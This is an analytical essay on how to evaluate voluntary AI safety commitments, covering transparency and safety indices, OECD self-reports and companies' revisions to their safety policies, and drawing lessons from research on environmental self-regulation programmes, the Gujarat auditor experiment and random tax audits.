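Two of the same researchers, Klyman and Bommasani, also worked on an index that avoids the ambiguity of a zero by measuring only disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examines how open the developers of large general-purpose models are. It covers 13 companies and 100 indicators, according to the project's official page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). A company that discloses nothing about a subject is opaque on that subject, whatever it does in private, so a zero accurately reflects its transparency.

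Seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Meta, submitted reports on their own flagship models. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), the researchers prepared the reports for the other six, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. This may affect the scores, because a company that compiles its own report can point to documents that an outsider would miss.

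The December 2025 scores were worse than before, and Stanford HAI titled its summary *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). But the researchers had added indicators, raised the bar for several existing ones, and scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time. The average could have fallen because companies disclosed less, because the indicators were harder to meet, or because the newcomers disclosed little. Comparing only the companies in both editions, on only the indicators that did not change, would separate these explanations.

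The index can support a claim that the public knows less than it used to about how companies build and monitor their models. It cannot show that the companies' safeguards have got worse, because a company that fully describes a poor security programme will outscore one that says nothing about an excellent one.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to judge conduct more directly. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the latest edition in July. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies and 37 indicators up to 3 June, using company documents, research papers, news reports, benchmark results and a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts each graded the companies in up to six domains, using absolute standards and their own weighting of the indicators. The institute averaged the experts'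 grades within each domain, then averaged the domain grades.

The table gives the overall results and the grades in two of the domains. Scores run from 0 to 4.3.

| Company | Overall | Current harms | Information sharing | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | B- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D- | D+ | Yes |
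| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | C- | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | C- | D | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D- | D- | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | D- | No |

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. They averaged 1.83, and the other four averaged 0.58. Careful companies may be more willing to answer questions, or answering may give the graders more to reward. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud scored nearly the same, though only Z.ai answered, which suggests that answering alone does little to raise a score.

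The same problem affects changes in grades over time. xAI had answered the survey for earlier editions but did not answer this one, and its grade fell from a D to an F. The graders found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at the company. xAI may have cut back on safety or stopped describing what it does, and its grade would have fallen in much the same way in either case.

The "current harms" domain depends least on what companies say about themselves. Four of its nine indicators are benchmarks of model behaviour, such as whether models refuse harmful requests. Outsiders can run such tests on a released model without relying on the developer's description of it. Meta, which came fourth overall, got a D- in this domain, below both Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. A good record on paper therefore doesn't always come with good behaviour under test. But the domain also covers matters such as military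 use and privacy, and one grader called it "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". Standard benchmarks also provide little evidence about what happens inside a company, such as whether staff monitored a training run.

Elsewhere the index relies mostly on disclosure. Five of the ten indicators for information sharing concern voluntary initiatives, such as signing the European Union's code of practice or answering the institute's own survey. A company can earn some of this credit just by joining, regardless of what it does afterwards. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify individual companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Treating 17% as the minimum level of compliance on model weights relied on the same assumption.

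The institute treats silence about model weight security differently from Wang and colleagues. Its index does not assess what companies spend on protecting weights because they rarely disclose it. A developer with poor weight security and nothing published about it would get zeros from Wang and colleagues but lose no marks from the institute. Neither method can identify that developer, and an overall grade from the institute should not reassure anyone about weight security.

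### Companies' own reports to the OECD

The G7 group of rich democracies chose to ask companies to report on themselves and to publish the answers without scoring them. Its Hiroshima process produced a code of conduct for advanced AI in 2023. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, then designed a questionnaire around the code's 11 actions and launched it in February 2025, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Reporting is voluntary, and the OECD publishes each response in full but warns that it does not review, screen or verify any of them.

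By the end of November 2026, the OECD's website listed 60 reports, 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported in both years, as did a preparatory school in Korea. The operator of the Paris metro reported in 2026. No organisation from China appears on the list. The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of how much the public knows about frontier developers.

The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* analysed submissions from 20 organisations in the first round. In a summary of the findings, the OECD described a "cultural shift towards voluntary transparency". The submissions can't establish such a shift, because they came only from organisations that had volunteered to be transparent. Evidence of a wider shift would have to include companies that didn't submit.

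The reports also vary in how informative they are. The questionnaire asks how an organisation protects its model weights and whether it has a programme for detecting insider threats. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers both questions, and most of the others, by referring to sections of the company's Transparency Hub. The hub may contain full answers, but Anthropic can edit it, so the OECD's copy does not preserve what the company was claiming in April 2025. OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* instead names two outside groups that had tested the company's o1 model, Apollo and METR, and says where OpenAI had reported their findings. A reader could ask either group whether the account is accurate.

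Unverified self-reports can become evidence about conduct mainly through specific, dated claims, which can later turn out to be false. A company that made such a claim in public will find it harder to say that outsiders misunderstood. General descriptions of good practice create no such risk, and Hiroshima reports can consist almost entirely of them.

The OECD launched a second version of the questionnaire in May 2026, with different questions for organisations that develop models and those that only use them. More than 50 organisations pledged to complete it, according to the OECD (2026). Mistral was one of them, but six months later it was not on the list of reports. It may still submit one, since the OECD accepts reports at any time. Anyone can check whether it has, which is rarely true of promises about what a company does internally.

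### When a company rewrites its own policy

A company that writes its own safety policy can raise its compliance rate by changing the policy, without changing its conduct. Suppose a developer has made ten commitments and keeps seven, so its compliance rate is 70%. If it deletes the three it was breaking, the rate rises to 100%. It could get the same result by weakening those three until its existing conduct satisfies them.

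Some developers had pledged to pause development unilaterally if their models approached certain red lines. The Future of Life Institute found that by mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped such pledges. Anthropic did so in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the institute urged the company to reverse the change. The institute's graders called the industry's revisions a "moving goalpost". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted the findings as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

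The case for these changes is mainly about competition. Some of the four companies now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both said they supported having the option to slow or pause frontier development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time and on terms that others could verify. A developer that stops alone may achieve little except to leave less careful rivals in the lead. If that is right, the original promise was unwise, and withdrawing it openly is better than keeping it on paper and ignoring it. Still, these companies already had competitors when they made the promise, so it is fair to ask why the argument persuaded them only later.

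Whatever its merits, the change to a conditional pledge makes the later record less informative. Under an unconditional pledge, a company that reached a red line and carried on would be in breach, and outsiders who learned of it could say so. If the pledge applies only when rivals pause too, the company can carry on without breaching it as long as one major rival does the same.

Anthropic has also rewritten two of the thresholds that determine when its models count as dangerous. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the change to the novel weapons threshold, which used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to build such weapons and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic reported that its models may give such people significant help but do not meet the new threshold,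 so the same models could have met the old one.

The new wording may be an improvement, because "significantly help" is vague and a good textbook might cross that threshold. But only someone with access to Anthropic's internal data could judge whether the company changed the wording because it was imprecise or because its models were about to cross the threshold. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has an oversight role at the company, can now demand an outside audit of its risk reports, but The Next Web found that it had not asked for one. Anthropic did disclose enough for outsiders to work out that the threshold moved and roughly where the models stand against both versions. If it had published only the result under the new wording, outsiders would have known only that the model passed.

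Scoring companies against their own policies also penalizes those that promise the most. Mistral has not published a full safety framework, so it has almost no commitments of its own to break, while Anthropic's long policy contains many. The Future of Life Institute avoids this problem by grading every company's framework on the same indicators. Anthropic's framework got a B- even after the revision, the highest grade of the nine, and Mistral got an F. These grades compare what the policies promise and don't measure whether either company keeps those promises.

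## Comparing members with non-members: environmental programmes

Economists have tried since the 1990s to estimate what firms in voluntary pollution programmes would have done without them. They often disagreed, even though they had advantages that nobody studying AI has: thousands of factories, many of them outside the programmes, and pollution that could be measured in pounds.

### Splitting the gap in two

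The difference between a programme's members and everyone else has two parts:

**observed gap = effect on members + selection bias**

A programme's effect on its members is the difference between what they did and what they would have done without it. Selection bias is the difference between what members would have done without the programme and what non-members did.

Suppose members of a programme cut their pollution by 10% and non-members cut theirs by 4%, a gap of 6 percentage points. If the members would have cut theirs by 9% without the programme, its effect is 1 point and selection accounts for the other 5. Crediting the programme with the whole gap would overstate its effect sixfold.

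Selection can also make a useful programme look harmful. Suppose the members run old, dirty plants and would have cut only 2% on their own, but the programme helps them reach 5%. Non-members cut 6%. The programme's effect is +3 percentage points, but selection bias is −4, so the gap between members and non-members is −1.

Harrison recounts in *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs* that researchers who studied energy conservation schemes in the 1970s and 1980s disagreed about which of these cases was more common. Some thought volunteers were mostly people who could save energy cheaply and would have done so anyway. Others thought volunteers had the most to gain because they had done the least so far. Harrison expects the first case to be more common in programmes that offer recognition but no subsidy, as most AI pledges do.

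Anyone with the data can calculate the 10% and the 4%. The 9% is the counterfactual, which the studies below estimate in different ways.

### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry launched Responsible Care in October 1989. The industry's reputation had collapsed during the 1980s, above all after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Its trade association made the programme a condition of membership. The programme's codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no emissions targets. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association did not require outside verification, and in the programme's first decade it expelled nobody for falling short.

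King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) tested whether Responsible Care had made a difference. It used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which larger American factories must report their releases of listed chemicals, whether or not they belong to a voluntary programme. The data covered 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 were members of Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

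King and Lenox weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity, because some chemicals are thousands of times as dangerous as others. Large plants also emit more than small ones, so for each segment of the industry in each year, they estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit. They then scored each plant by how far it was above or below that figure.

The firms that joined were dirtier than others of their size and type. They also improved more slowly than non-members, even after King and Lenox adjusted for size, initial emissions and other recorded differences. But firms also differ in unrecorded ways, such as how much their managers care about pollution. King and Lenox therefore also ran a fixed-effects model, which removes the influence of a firm's permanent traits by, in effect, comparing each firm with itself before and after it joined or left. In this analysis, membership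 had no statistically significant effect, meaning that chance could easily explain the difference they found.

That second result is based on few firms, because most members had joined at the start and stayed, so their status never changed. With so few firms to study, the analysis could have missed a real effect.

King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the programme began. The industry as a whole improved faster from 1990 onwards, but members improved no faster than they had before. They suggested this might be because the programme did more for non-members than for members, perhaps by drawing public attention to the firms outside it. This would be a problem for any comparison of the two groups, because a programme that improves everybody equally creates no gap between them.

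The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly 50% over the decade. The trade association could have truthfully published that figure, and a reader with no comparison group might well have credited Responsible Care with the decline.

*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, used instrumental variables to deal with selection. An instrumental variable is something that makes a firm more likely to join but has no other connection with the outcome. A lottery for places in the programme would be ideal. Without one, the study relied on the fact that firms joined as a whole while pollution happened plant by plant. Suppose local politicians press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, for reasons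 that have nothing to do with Louisiana, so that plant's membership is closer to the result of a lottery.

The method fails if Dow uses what it learned in New Jersey to clean up its plants in Louisiana. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger had to assume that such learning made little difference, and they tested the assumption statistically.

One study followed 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. Before any adjustment, toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year among members and by 2.6% among non-members. After the researchers adjusted for selection and other differences between the plants, they found that membership did not reduce pollution per employee on average, and in several versions of the analysis it raised toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee by 7–9%. In a later study of 3,278 plants, the same researchers estimated that membership had raised toxicity-weighted pollution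 by 15.9%.

King and Lenox had suggested that joining an environmental programme could make a plant dirtier because membership works as a kind of insurance. A member can point to the programme when critics complain, and may then put less effort into cutting pollution. The size of the increase is uncertain because it varied so much with the sample and the measure, but neither pair of researchers found that Responsible Care had reduced its members' emissions.

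The industry later added outside checks. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that the industry responded to the research by pointing to a new management system and a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. King himself wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the industry had also created a system for disciplining non-compliant firms, and that these changes seemed to have helped. He based this on evidence that members had become more likely to run environmental management systems that were reducing the generation of toxic chemicals.

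How much such checks add depends on what the inspectors look at. According to Harrison, independent auditors in the Canadian version of Responsible Care checked whether a plant had every element of the management system but did not assess its environmental performance, so a plant could pass while its emissions rose.

### The 33/50 programme

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started 33/50 in 1991 and named it after its targets: cuts of 33% by the end of 1992 and 50% by the end of 1995 in releases of the 17 chemicals it covered. A firm could join by writing to the agency and pledging a reduction of any size. By 1995 total releases had fallen by 55%, and many people, including the EPA, cited the programme as proof that voluntary methods could work. Harrison recalculated the figure, excluding one group of reductions after another:

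| Reductions counted | Fall in releases by 1995 |
|---|---|
| All firms, measured from 1988 | 55% |
| All firms, measured from 1990 | 47% |
| Members only, as a share of all firms' 1990 releases | 32% |
| Members' cuts beyond the non-members' rate, as a share of all firms' 1990 releases | 11% |

The EPA measured progress from 1988, three years before the programme began, so the 55% included cuts that the programme could not have caused. A similar Canadian programme, ARET, let each plant choose its own base year, so firms could pick a year when their emissions had been unusually high. Participants reported that their emissions had fallen 67% by the end of 1998, but about half of that fall happened before the programme began.

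The last two rows of the table are calculated from the members' share of the pollution. According to Innes and Sam, members accounted for 58.8% of releases in 1990. Members cut their releases by 55%, which is 32% of total releases. Non-members cut theirs by 36% without having promised anything. If members would have made the same 36% cut without the programme, only the remaining 19 points could be due to it, which is 11% of total releases (19% of 58.8%).

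Harrison concluded that the true effect was probably below 11%, because firms that already planned large cuts may have signed up to get credit for them. Other laws also contributed to the reductions. Two of the 17 chemicals, which accounted for 27% of the reductions between 1990 and 1995, were being phased out under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

Economists who modelled selection more formally reached very different conclusions. In *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, Khanna and Damon (1999) studied chemical firms and corrected for members having chosen to join. They found that the programme did reduce releases, by an amount Innes and Sam put at less than 19%.

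Innes and Sam's own estimate was much larger. They followed 319 manufacturing firms from 1989 to 1995 and estimated how likely each was to join, given its size, past inspections and other recorded traits. A firm that joined even though its traits made this unlikely probably had some unrecorded reason. Their method then estimated whether such reasons were also linked to pollution, and corrected for any link. They concluded that the programme had cut members' releases by more than 45% of their 1990 level, with most of the effect in the first year.

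They also had evidence against the suspicion that members were claiming credit for cuts made before they joined. Between 1988 and 1990, the firms in their sample that later joined cut releases by 18.5%, while those that stayed out cut theirs by 35.5%.

Still, the 45% estimate is hard to accept. Across the whole programme, members' releases fell by about 59% between 1990 and 1996 and non-members' by about 43%, a gap of 16 points. If the programme's effect was 45 points, selection bias must have been about −29 points, which means members would have cut releases by only about 14% without the programme, a third of what non-members achieved. This is only a rough check, because the figures cover slightly different firms and years, but it shows that the estimate depends much more on the correction for selection bias than on the gap itself.

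Other researchers found that the benefit disappeared when they changed the analysis:

- Emissions were falling everywhere in the early 1990s, for reasons such as new laws and better technology. Vidovic and Khanna argued in 2007 that Khanna and Damon's effect vanishes after an adjustment for changes over time that affected all firms. But Innes and Sam made such an adjustment too, with a wider range of industries, and still found a large effect.
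- Gamper-Rabindran found in 2006 that the favourable result for the chemical industry reversed when she excluded the two ozone-depleting chemicals, as Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih (2007), in *Evaluating Voluntary Climate Programs in the US*, report.
- A firm might join with only some of its plants. *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* (2012) found that members reduced their releases significantly faster than non-members, and that the effect looked weaker in an analysis that recorded membership firm by firm. But Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, also looked at individual plants and found little evidence of a benefit.

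Two studies provide some evidence of how the programme could have worked. According to *Inducing pollution prevention adoption*, members were 38% more likely than non-members to adopt practices that prevent pollution. *How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution* followed about 12,000 plants until 2013 and found that members adopted more methods both for producing less waste and for recycling or treating it. Only the higher rate of recycling and treatment lasted after the programme ended.

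These researchers all had public data on the same 17 chemicals, but they disagreed on whether the programme had cut members' releases by nearly half or not at all.

### Climate Wise and the 1605(b) register

The EPA's Climate Wise programme, which began in 1993, asked industrial firms to estimate their greenhouse gas emissions, pledge specific steps to reduce them and report on progress. The 1605(b) register, named after a section of the Energy Policy Act of 1992, only collected reports. Morgenstern and colleagues evaluated both by matching each member with a similar non-member.

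It is difficult to find a non-member that resembles a member in size, industry, region, growth and energy use all at once, so Morgenstern and colleagues combined these traits into one number, the estimated chance that a plant would join. They paired a plant that joined with one that had almost the same chance of joining but did not, and compared how the two plants' spending on fuel and electricity changed over the next one to three years. They found the non-members in the Census Bureau's confidential records. Climate Wise members included 2,311 plants, about 1% of the plants in the census data, which left many non-members to choose from.

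Morgenstern and colleagues estimated that each programme had changed energy spending by no more than 10%, and probably by less than 5%. Neither had a clear effect on spending on fuel. Climate Wise members spent slightly more on electricity for up to two years, and those in the 1605(b) register spent 4–8% less for at least three. The researchers were inclined to discount the increase among Climate Wise members, which could have arisen because fast-growing plants were more likely to join. Their measure, energy spending, would have missed some real improvements, since a chemical plant can cut its emissions of nitrous oxide, a powerful greenhouse gas, without saving energy.

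Matching can account only for recorded traits, so Morgenstern and colleagues also tried a correction for unrecorded ones, similar to Innes and Sam's. For the same programme, it implied that joining had cut electricity spending by 76% or raised it by 82%, depending on the year plants joined. The correction needs a factor that affects whether a plant joins but not how much energy it uses. The two candidates they had, distance from an EPA office and local membership of an environmental group, hardly predicted joining. They sensibly put little weight on these results.

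The 1605(b) register also shows how voluntary reports can mislead. Firms could report on the whole company or on selected projects, and could measure reductions against a past year or their own estimate of what would have happened otherwise. Reported cuts in direct emissions grew from 63 million metric tons in 1994 to 277 million in 2004. According to Morgenstern and colleagues, Lyon and Kim found that electricity companies in the register were larger than non-participants and had higher and faster-growing emissions. Taking part had no measurable effect on their carbon emissions per unit of output. In a later version of the work, Kim and Lyon found that participants as a group had reported reductions while their actual emissions rose.

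All of those reports could have been true, because a company that saves 50,000 tons at one power station and emits an extra 200,000 at another can report only the saving. Kim and Lyon could detect this only because they had figures for the companies' total emissions from outside the register.

### Pooling the results

In 2008, Darnall and Sides combined nine studies from 1999 to 2007, covering more than 30,000 firms. EPOnline's *Study: Voluntary Programs Fall Short of Expectations* reports that non-members performed 7.7% better than members overall, and 24% better than members of programmes in which firms monitored themselves. Darnall attributed this to programmes without outside monitoring attracting firms that want the credit without the effort.

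Pooling many studies reduces random error but does not remove a bias that the studies share. If selection makes members look 5 points worse in each of nine studies, the average will be off by the same 5 points. The 24% figure has the same weakness, because firms with poor records may prefer programmes without inspectors. The result fits what happened under Responsible Care, but it does not prove that outside monitoring would have improved the same firms.

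Morgenstern and Pizer also edited a book of case studies from the United States, Europe and Japan, and summarised it in the magazine Resources. They estimated the effects at between zero and 28%, with the largest for 33/50, and at no more than 10% for energy programmes. In one of the weakest cases, German cement makers pledged in 1995 to use less fuel, but their efficiency then improved at about the same yearly rate as over the previous two decades. Coglianese and Nash, who reviewed the field, likewise found that measurable effects were generally small. They concluded that voluntary programmes work best when a government verifies members' claims and could plausibly regulate if they fail.

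Nearly all of these estimates compare having a programme with having none. A legislature choosing between a voluntary regime and a law needs to compare the programme with what the law would have achieved. Harrison points out that people tend to judge voluntary programmes against doing nothing and regulations against perfect compliance, which favours the voluntary programmes.

### The inventory that made the studies possible

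The research on Responsible Care and 33/50 depended on the Toxics Release Inventory. A factory with at least ten full-time employees has to report if it makes or processes 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical in a year, or uses more than 10,000 pounds. This duty applies to both members and non-members, so researchers had a comparison group. It also began before either programme, so researchers could see what firms had been doing before joining. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be "almost impossible" in many industries.

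Voluntary agreements rarely generate such data themselves. Harrison cites a 1997 European Commission study of 137 voluntary agreements. Of these, 118 did not require firms to report their monitoring results, and 47 did not require any monitoring.

The inventory is compulsory, but factories still prepare their own figures with little oversight, and the law lets them estimate their releases instead of measuring them. A factory can therefore report a fall in releases just by changing how it estimates them. Harrison also describes a concern that factories reclassified waste so that they no longer had to report it. If a factory releases 100 tons every year and starts to label 20 of them as recycling, it appears to have cut its pollution by 20%.

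Harrison does not quantify these errors, but at least one part of the database was very unreliable. Factories also had to report the ratio of each year's production to the previous year's, and King and Lenox used these ratios to estimate plant size. According to Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, a plant whose output had fallen by 20% might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

Inaccurate reports do not necessarily ruin a comparison. If every firm always reports 80% of its true emissions, the percentage changes will still be right. Errors matter more when they differ between members and non-members or change when a firm joins a programme. King and Lenox acknowledged that members of Responsible Care might have looked dirtier than non-members because they reported more carefully.

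Accurate totals can mislead too. Releases in Canada's equivalent inventory fell by 30% between 1993 and 1998, but Harrison and Antweiler found that releases adjusted for toxicity rose by 9%, because the mix of chemicals had become more dangerous. Among plants that reported throughout, releases fell by 37%, but they rose by 7% when the researchers left out the pulp and paper industry, which faced new regulations, and a single Quebec factory that had changed its processes after enforcement action. Most of the improvement had apparently come from ordinary regulation, although many people had credited the inventory with shaming firms into voluntary cuts.

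### Could anyone do this for AI?

Few of these methods would work on the Joint Commitment or the testing framework, partly because there are so few frontier developers. Suppose companies' yearly improvement on some measure of safety typically varies by 20 percentage points around the average, for reasons unrelated to any pledge. With 130 members and 1,370 non-members, roughly the numbers in King and Lenox's study, a gap of about 4 points between the groups would rule out chance by the usual standard. With six members and three non-members, the gap would have to be more than 30 points. None of the programmes above had an undisputed effect close to that size.

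The number of companies that stay out also matters. Only about 13% of the firms the EPA invited joined 33/50, which left thousands for comparison. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger observed that in other concentrated industries almost every firm tends to adopt a self-regulatory programme at the same time, which makes its effects hard to identify. The six signatories of the Joint Commitment fit this pattern.

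Each method has its own difficulty. Matching would have to rely mostly on Chinese or European developers, which face different laws and have access to different amounts of computing power. A before-and-after comparison can separate the effect of a pledge from the effects of other events only if companies join at different times, and these six joined on the same day. An instrumental variable would have to make some companies more likely to sign without otherwise affecting their safety work. Dependence on government contracts would not qualify, because a government customer can also demand better security directly. Even a perfect instrument would be of little use with nine companies.

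Choosing what to measure may be the hardest problem. King and Lenox used routine emissions because chemical accidents were too rare to provide much evidence about a firm's performance. Factories release chemicals all the time, and researchers can add up the releases by weighting them for toxicity. The AI disasters that most worry governments are rare or have never happened, and there is no accepted equivalent of a toxicity-weighted pound. Benchmarks like those in the AI Safety Index would allow some comparison of signatories with other companies, but they don't cover the monitoring during training promised in the Joint Commitment. Companies could also improve their scores while more serious risks grew, much as Canadian factories released fewer tons of chemicals but more toxic ones.

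Researchers might do better to compare models instead of companies, much as the 33/50 researchers switched from comparing firms to comparing plants. A developer releases several models a year, and a regime that applied only above a published threshold would leave some of them just below it. If models just above the threshold had clearly better safeguards than those just below, the regime would be a likely reason. But the same staff usually work on both, so improvements made for the covered models may reach the others. The difference in safeguards would then be smaller than the regime's effect, and could be zero even if the regime had improved every model the company made.

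## Random checks and experiments that measure hidden violations

The studies of pollution programmes relied mostly on factories' own reports. Inspectors can look for violations directly, but what they find depends on which firms they inspect. Bennear and Coglianese (2004) point out in *Evaluating Environmental Policies* that agencies may choose these firms at random, in response to complaints, or by size or past record.

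Suppose 100 of 1,000 factories are breaking a rule. An agency inspects the 50 that attract the most complaints and finds violations at 30 of them. That 60% violation rate is correct for those 50 factories but far too high for the rest. If the agency instead inspects 50 factories chosen at random, it should find violations at about five of them, and that 10% rate is a fair estimate for all 1,000. Random selection also prevents companies from choosing what outsiders see.

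### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) used random checks to measure how much auditors were hiding, and an experiment to test whether different incentives would make them more honest.

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plants chose and paid their own auditors. Under the rules, the regulator could bar auditors who filed false reports, and could close plants or cut off their water and electricity. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while researchers estimated that a proper one would cost a typical textile plant about 40,000. Many auditors were therefore probably skipping some of the measurements.

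The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, the researchers put a random half of them under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about the 20%, but nobody announced the visits.
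- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements earned more. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at some plants under the old rules, where auditors were not expecting it. These are the results for particulates (soot and dust) from the plants' boilers:

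| Particulate readings at plants under the old rules | Ordinary audits | Repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Above the legal limit | 7% | 59% |
| Just below it (75–100% of the limit) | 73% | 19% |

Across all pollutants, 44% of the repeat measurements were above the limit, compared with 16% of the auditors' readings. Even if every violation the auditors reported was real, only about a third of actual violations reached the regulator, and only about one in eight for particulates. These figures are not exact for the whole region because the researchers prioritized plants whose auditors also worked under the new rules.

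The plants may have caused some of the discrepancy. Auditors came by appointment, so a plant could run its pollution controls properly for the day. But that would not explain why so many readings fell just below the limit, or why auditors also overstated pollution at some very clean plants. Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors were making up readings that narrowly passed.

The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29% of readings to about 5%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more violations at the plants under the new rules, so better auditors do not explain the drop. Auditors still made up some readings under the new rules, where 39% of their particulate readings were just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat measurements.

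Plants also polluted less once their auditors were more honest. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the research network the four economists belong to, puts the reduction at 28%. Nearly all of it was in water pollution. The 0.21 estimate depends heavily on a few very dirty plants under the old rules, and falls to 0.11 if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped. The researchers had reason to think those readings were genuine, since the same plants had poor records and high readings for other pollutants.

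The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the plants that cleaned up were the worst polluters, and most of them remained above the limit. Judging the reform by compliance alone would therefore have missed its main benefit. The worst polluters had the most to fear from an honest audit, because the regulator ordered or threatened closure or disconnection in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was only slightly over. Honest audits may do less to change conduct in a voluntary AI regime, where no regulator can punish what they reveal.

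The experiment cannot separate the effects of the four changes, because every plant under the new rules got all of them. The researchers argued that the changes reinforced each other. For example, an auditor who expects repeat measurements may still underreport pollution to please a client who can rehire him, and an auditor with a randomly assigned client may still skip measurements if the fee does not cover them. The researchers had some evidence on individual changes, but not from random assignment. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus mattered. Auditors whose work at a plant under the old rules had recently been checked also became more accurate at such plants.

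The study therefore supports the whole package of reforms more strongly than any single reform, such as paying AI auditors from a common fund. In 2015, Gujarat introduced software that assigns auditors at random across the state. J-PAL also mentions a fixed price for audits, but not repeat measurements. If the state left out repeat measurements, we can't use the experiment to predict how honest its auditors will be.

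### Random tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) also depends on self-reporting. To estimate how much income people leave out, it audits a random sample of individual tax returns and scales up the results. It combines this figure with other data to estimate the "tax gap", the difference between the tax people owe and what they pay voluntarily and on time. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. According to its report *Tax Gap* (2024), taxpayers owed about $3.3 trillion a year from 2014 to 2016 and paid 85% of it voluntarily and on time.

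Misreporting is much more common where the IRS has little or nothing to compare a return with. According to Johnson's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, taxpayers report their wages, which employers also report to the IRS, with 99% accuracy. The misreporting rate is about 55% for income with little or no third-party reporting, such as some farm, rental and small-business income.

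Third-party reports may not account for the whole difference, because employers also withhold tax from wages. The IRS has found that compliance is higher with third-party reports and higher still when the payer also withholds tax. Even so, the comparison suggests a way to make AI companies' reports more reliable. A cloud provider could tell a government directly how much computing power a developer had used, and officials could compare that with the developer's account of its training runs.

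Random audits can be slow. The IRS's figures for the 2022 tax year still rest largely on audits of returns from 2014 to 2016, and Johnson reports that the agency has delayed the update due in autumn 2025. An AI developer may replace its models and its safety policy several times in that time. The audits also miss some income, especially from offshore accounts and complicated partnerships. According to GAO, the IRS acknowledges that even its best examiners may not find everything in the most complex returns.

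### Estimating what inspectors miss

Inspectors can miss violations even when cases are chosen at random. The IRS therefore adjusts the results of its random audits with detection-controlled estimation, which uses differences between auditors to estimate how much they missed. The adjustment raised its estimate of tax lost to individuals' underreporting from $145 billion to $278 billion a year, so nearly half of the estimated total is tax that auditors did not find.

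Feinstein (1989), in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, applied the method to more than 1,000 Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspections. He modelled how likely a plant was to break the rules and how likely an inspection was to detect a violation, and allowed for violations that persisted from one inspection to the next. This let him study which plants were most prone to violations separately from how well inspectors found them.

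The basic idea is easiest to see with two inspectors who each visit 100 plants, assigned at random. The first reports violations at 30 plants and the second at 15. Their plants should be about equally good on average, so the second inspector probably misses at least half of the violations. But the first may miss some too:

| First inspector's detection rate | Second inspector's detection rate | True violation rate |
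|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 30% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 40% |
| 50% | 25% | 60% |

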